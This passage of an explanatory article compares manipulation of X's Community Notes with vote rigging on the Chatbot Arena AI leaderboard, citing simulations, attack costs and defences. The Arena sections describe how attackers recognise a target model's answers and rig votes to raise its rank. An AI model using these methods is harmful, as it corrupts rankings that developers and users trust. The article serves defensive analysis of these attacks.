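Coordinated raters marked down helpful notes only if those notes leaned one way, as supporters of a party might do to protect their own side's posts. Targeted notes were visibly harmed once these raters made up about 5% of the total. At about 20%, none of the helpful notes in the targeted group were published, while the other group's notes were unaffected. The threshold may be higher than 12% because the algorithm can treat one-sided ratings as bias and partly discount them.

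Polarization among honest raters makes such an attack easier. Suppressing 90% of the targeted helpful notes took between 5% and 19% of raters, depending on how polarized raters were and whether they mostly rated notes from their own side or the other.

An organiser could watch for a sudden fall in one group's publication rate, which dropped from about 20% to 1% in the simulation. But they would have to group the notes without using the algorithm's own estimates of bias, because those become less accurate during an attack.

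### How far the simulation applies to X

Making up 12% of the real dataset's roughly 1.15 million raters would take 138,000 people. A real attacker could need far fewer, because they could send every account to the same few notes, while the simulated bad raters rated whatever notes came their way. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, so about 11 accounts could supply 12% of them.

A small group of this kind couldn't corrupt the consensus across the site, so the filter would still work. But it wouldn't catch accounts that behave well most of the time, since it tolerates mistakes on a third of valid ratings. A live test should include such accounts with long, honest records, which the simulation didn't test.

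Other choices could make the simulation too harsh or too lenient. The bad raters knew each note's true helpfulness, which no real person does. Everyone's bias was a single number, matching the algorithm's assumption, though real opinions vary in more ways. More than one combination of settings also reproduced the real mix of ratings. For uncoordinated raters, the researchers ran each combination of numbers and behaviour only once, so 12% is approximate. They ran each coordinated attack 100 times.

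The simulation also modelled only the ratings, while the live system uses other signals. In documentation from March 2025, X describes a separate model that identifies notes likely to lose their Helpful status soon after gaining it, partly by checking whether ratings arrive in bursts. Every note waits at least 30 minutes before publication, and a suspicious one can wait up to 180 minutes to collect more ratings. This makes it harder to get a bad note published with a burst of favourable ratings. The delay doesn't help a good note if attackers rate it down so that it never reaches the threshold for publication.

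Under another rule in that month's documentation, Community Notes can mark a note as Not Helpful if it gets poor ratings from both sides of the bias scale, with at least three raters on each. Raters on one side can't trigger this rule alone, although they can still keep the note unpublished.

X makes the algorithm and its data public so that anyone can audit them. X revised its scoring rules on 17 and 18 March 2025. An audit applies only to the version tested, so auditors need to repeat it after important changes.

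### Deadlock without an attacker

Many accurate notes failed on the live system in 2026, but a failed note isn't evidence of an attack. In June, posts on X claimed that a count of 24,000 late ballots in the Los Angeles mayoral election had included none for the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press had updated the candidates' totals in two batches a minute apart, and someone took a screenshot in between. Pratt had in fact received 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

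*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* examined 60 notes on 29 posts that spread the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes corrected the claim, eight defended it, and none of the 60 reached Helpful status. The accurate notes had plenty of ratings, and an independent tracking tool classed nearly all of the notes as "No Consensus", which is separate from its category for notes with too few ratings.

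Honest disagreement alone could explain this. In the earlier example, a note fails if just over a third of one camp rejects it, whether those people believe the rumour, dislike the correction's tone or have been told to reject it. The rule that blocked the 51 accurate notes also helped keep the eight false ones off the posts.

Larger studies point the same way. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, and attributed the shortage of notes on polarizing subjects to the system's design. An algorithm that requires cross-party support will publish fewer notes on subjects where the parties disagree, even if everybody rates sincerely.

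NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, counted false claims about the American midterm elections. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that only 13 of the posts NewsGuard found carried a note, and that 93.1% of the false claims had none. If the percentage refers to posts, there were about 190 of them. The count covers only what readers saw, so it doesn't establish why notes were missing. Perhaps nobody wrote one, too few people rated it, the raters split, or a group blocked it. X did not respond to a request for comment from the news agency AFP.

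Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, warned about manipulation when it examined plans to expand Meta's version of the programme. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, the Board said that AI makes it easier to create and run large networks of accounts. It also pointed out that a published note doesn't become final for two weeks, during which a flood of negative ratings could remove it. With the earlier example's figures, 21 hostile ratings would remove a note that had 92 favourable ones and no others.

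The Board's warning describes a risk, and Meta told the Board that it had detected no coordinated fake activity or gaming of the programme. The Board said it couldn't tell from Meta's information whether the safeguards were adequate. The warning isn't wholly independent of the simulation, since The Decoder also quotes Truong and colleagues' finding that 5% to 20% of raters can suppress targeted notes.

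The Board also warned that a harmful note can be published without any attacker, because two rival groups that share a prejudice against a minority may agree on it. The algorithm treats support from both ends of its scale as a sign of quality, but the minority may not be on that scale.

X would have to look at the accounts behind the votes to tell an attack from a deadlock. Honest partisans should rate disputed notes roughly as the model predicts from their past ratings. Accounts that previously approved similar notes and suddenly reject a few are more suspicious, especially if the same accounts rate every targeted note within minutes. X could replay the Los Angeles votes without the suspicious accounts to see whether the notes would have passed. These checks still wouldn't distinguish sincere supporters of a party from a group instructed to always vote for it.

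### Ranking AI models by anonymous vote

Arena uses visitors' votes to rank AI models. It fits a score to each model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one model's answers to the other's, using the same formula as a reward model. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to cheat.

The site's main protection is hiding which models wrote the two answers until after a visitor votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) tested this protection on 22 models. For most of them, the researchers could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. They warned the site's developers in August 2024, worked with them on defences, and ran their attacks only on an offline copy.

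A simulation then replayed about 1.7 million historical votes and added an attacker who voted only when the target model seemed to be one of the two being compared. The table shows what some changes in rank would require. Interactions include every prompt the attacker submits, even if no vote follows.

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
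| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attack needs few votes because many models have nearly equal scores. It needs about 65 times as many interactions as votes because the site chooses models at random and any one model rarely appears. Random assignment slows this attack more than honest visitors' votes do.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that random assignment gives less protection than this suggests. Every model's score depends on all the others, so an attacker can change the rank of a target model by voting on two other models. They replayed about 1.7 million votes on 129 models and compared an attacker who rigged only the comparisons that included the target with one who rigged every comparison. After 20,000 rigged votes, the target rose about four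 places when the attacker rigged only its own comparisons and about ten when the attacker rigged all of them.

Those 20,000 votes are only 1.2% of the total. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so the comparable figure in the table is interactions, not votes. In several of these tests the target started in 92nd place, and climbing ten places from there matters less to a developer than moving from second to first.

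In one test, the target rose one place with 27,000 ordinary votes and 15 places when the votes were rigged. The broader strategy raised a target by five or six places even when the target appeared in none of the new comparisons. Adding up to 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place on average.

### Which defences raised the cost

The leaderboard study calculates the cost of an attack as

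accounts × price per account + interactions × cost per interaction + cost of learning to recognise the target.

The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 in total if the site had no defences, with nearly all of that spent on learning to recognise the target. Chatbot Arena already had defences, so the estimate does not represent the actual cost of attacking it.

Limiting the number of prompts each account can submit raises the first term. With a limit of 100, moving from second to first would take 450 accounts. The researchers recommend combining this limit with a login through an email address, phone number or social media profile, so that each account takes some money or effort to create. However, people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous.

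The site could also ignore or discount votes on reused prompts. The researchers estimate that each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20. The prompts needed to move from second to first would cost $99,000 if every interaction required a new one, but only about $1,500 if only votes did. The site should therefore check all prompts, including those that don't lead to a vote.

The researchers also tested a statistical check that compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users. It caught attackers who voted at random on the models they didn't care about, but not those who followed the public ranking on those models. To catch the second group, the site could publish slightly wrong scores and look for people whose votes fit the errors. Larger errors made this work better but also made the public ranking less accurate. The check flags a user when honest voting would produce such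 an unusual pattern less than 1% of the time, so it would flag about 100 of every 10,000 honest users.

Min and colleagues tried three defences against their own attack. Suspending users who submitted the same verdict many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but an attacker can easily vary the verdicts. The statistical check caught some strategies, but the simulated attacker cut the detection rate to 20% by mixing in ordinary votes, and lost less than 15% of the gain in rank by doing so.

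The third defence discards votes that contradict a clear historical pattern. When it threw out every win by a model expected to lose more than 70% of the time, the broader strategies still gained six or seven places instead of nine or ten. The filter also deletes honest votes. If people prefer one model to another 75% of the time, it removes every vote for the weaker one, so the stronger model appears to win every time in the new data.

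In January 2025, Chatbot Arena had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote, and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. The site was adding a login and reCAPTCHA. It told the researchers that it wasn't aware of any attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, but the simulated attackers avoided detection well enough that a real attack could have gone unnoticed.

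### What each platform knows about its raters

| | Community Notes | Chatbot Arena in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | An account on X | Usually an anonymous visitor |
| Track record | Ratings over months or years | Recent votes, if the site can link them |
| Standard for judging raters | Final status of the notes they rated | Voting patterns of ordinary users |
| Who chooses the items | Raters choose which notes to rate | The site picks the two models at random |
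| Main defence | Support from both sides, and a filter on past ratings | Limits on each visitor, bot checks and hidden model names |
| Easiest way to do harm | Block a note | Move a model a few places |

Community Notes had an average of 115 ratings per rater in the June 2025 data, enough to estimate a rater's viewpoint and compare their new votes with their old ones. It could also use random assignment, as Arena does, by inviting randomly chosen raters from both sides to judge a disputed note and giving their ratings more weight than those of people who came to it uninvited. The invited raters would still split if the two sides sincerely disagreed.

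Raters on an anonymous site can easily escape a bad record by returning under a new identity, so filtering them by record is pointless. The site can only make each vote harder to cast and watch for unusual patterns. If Arena required a login, it could put new accounts on probation, but many honest visitors vote once and never come back, so they would never complete it.

Community Notes judges raters by a consensus they help create, and Arena has no right answers for questions of taste, so neither platform has a standard from outside the crowd. Community Notes could have experts check a random sample of factual notes, including ones still awaiting consensus, and include their verdicts in the rater scores. Raters who tried to block accurate notes would then see their scores fall even if they succeeded, and the same verdicts would let X use an influence limiter. Arena could do something similar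 only for questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.
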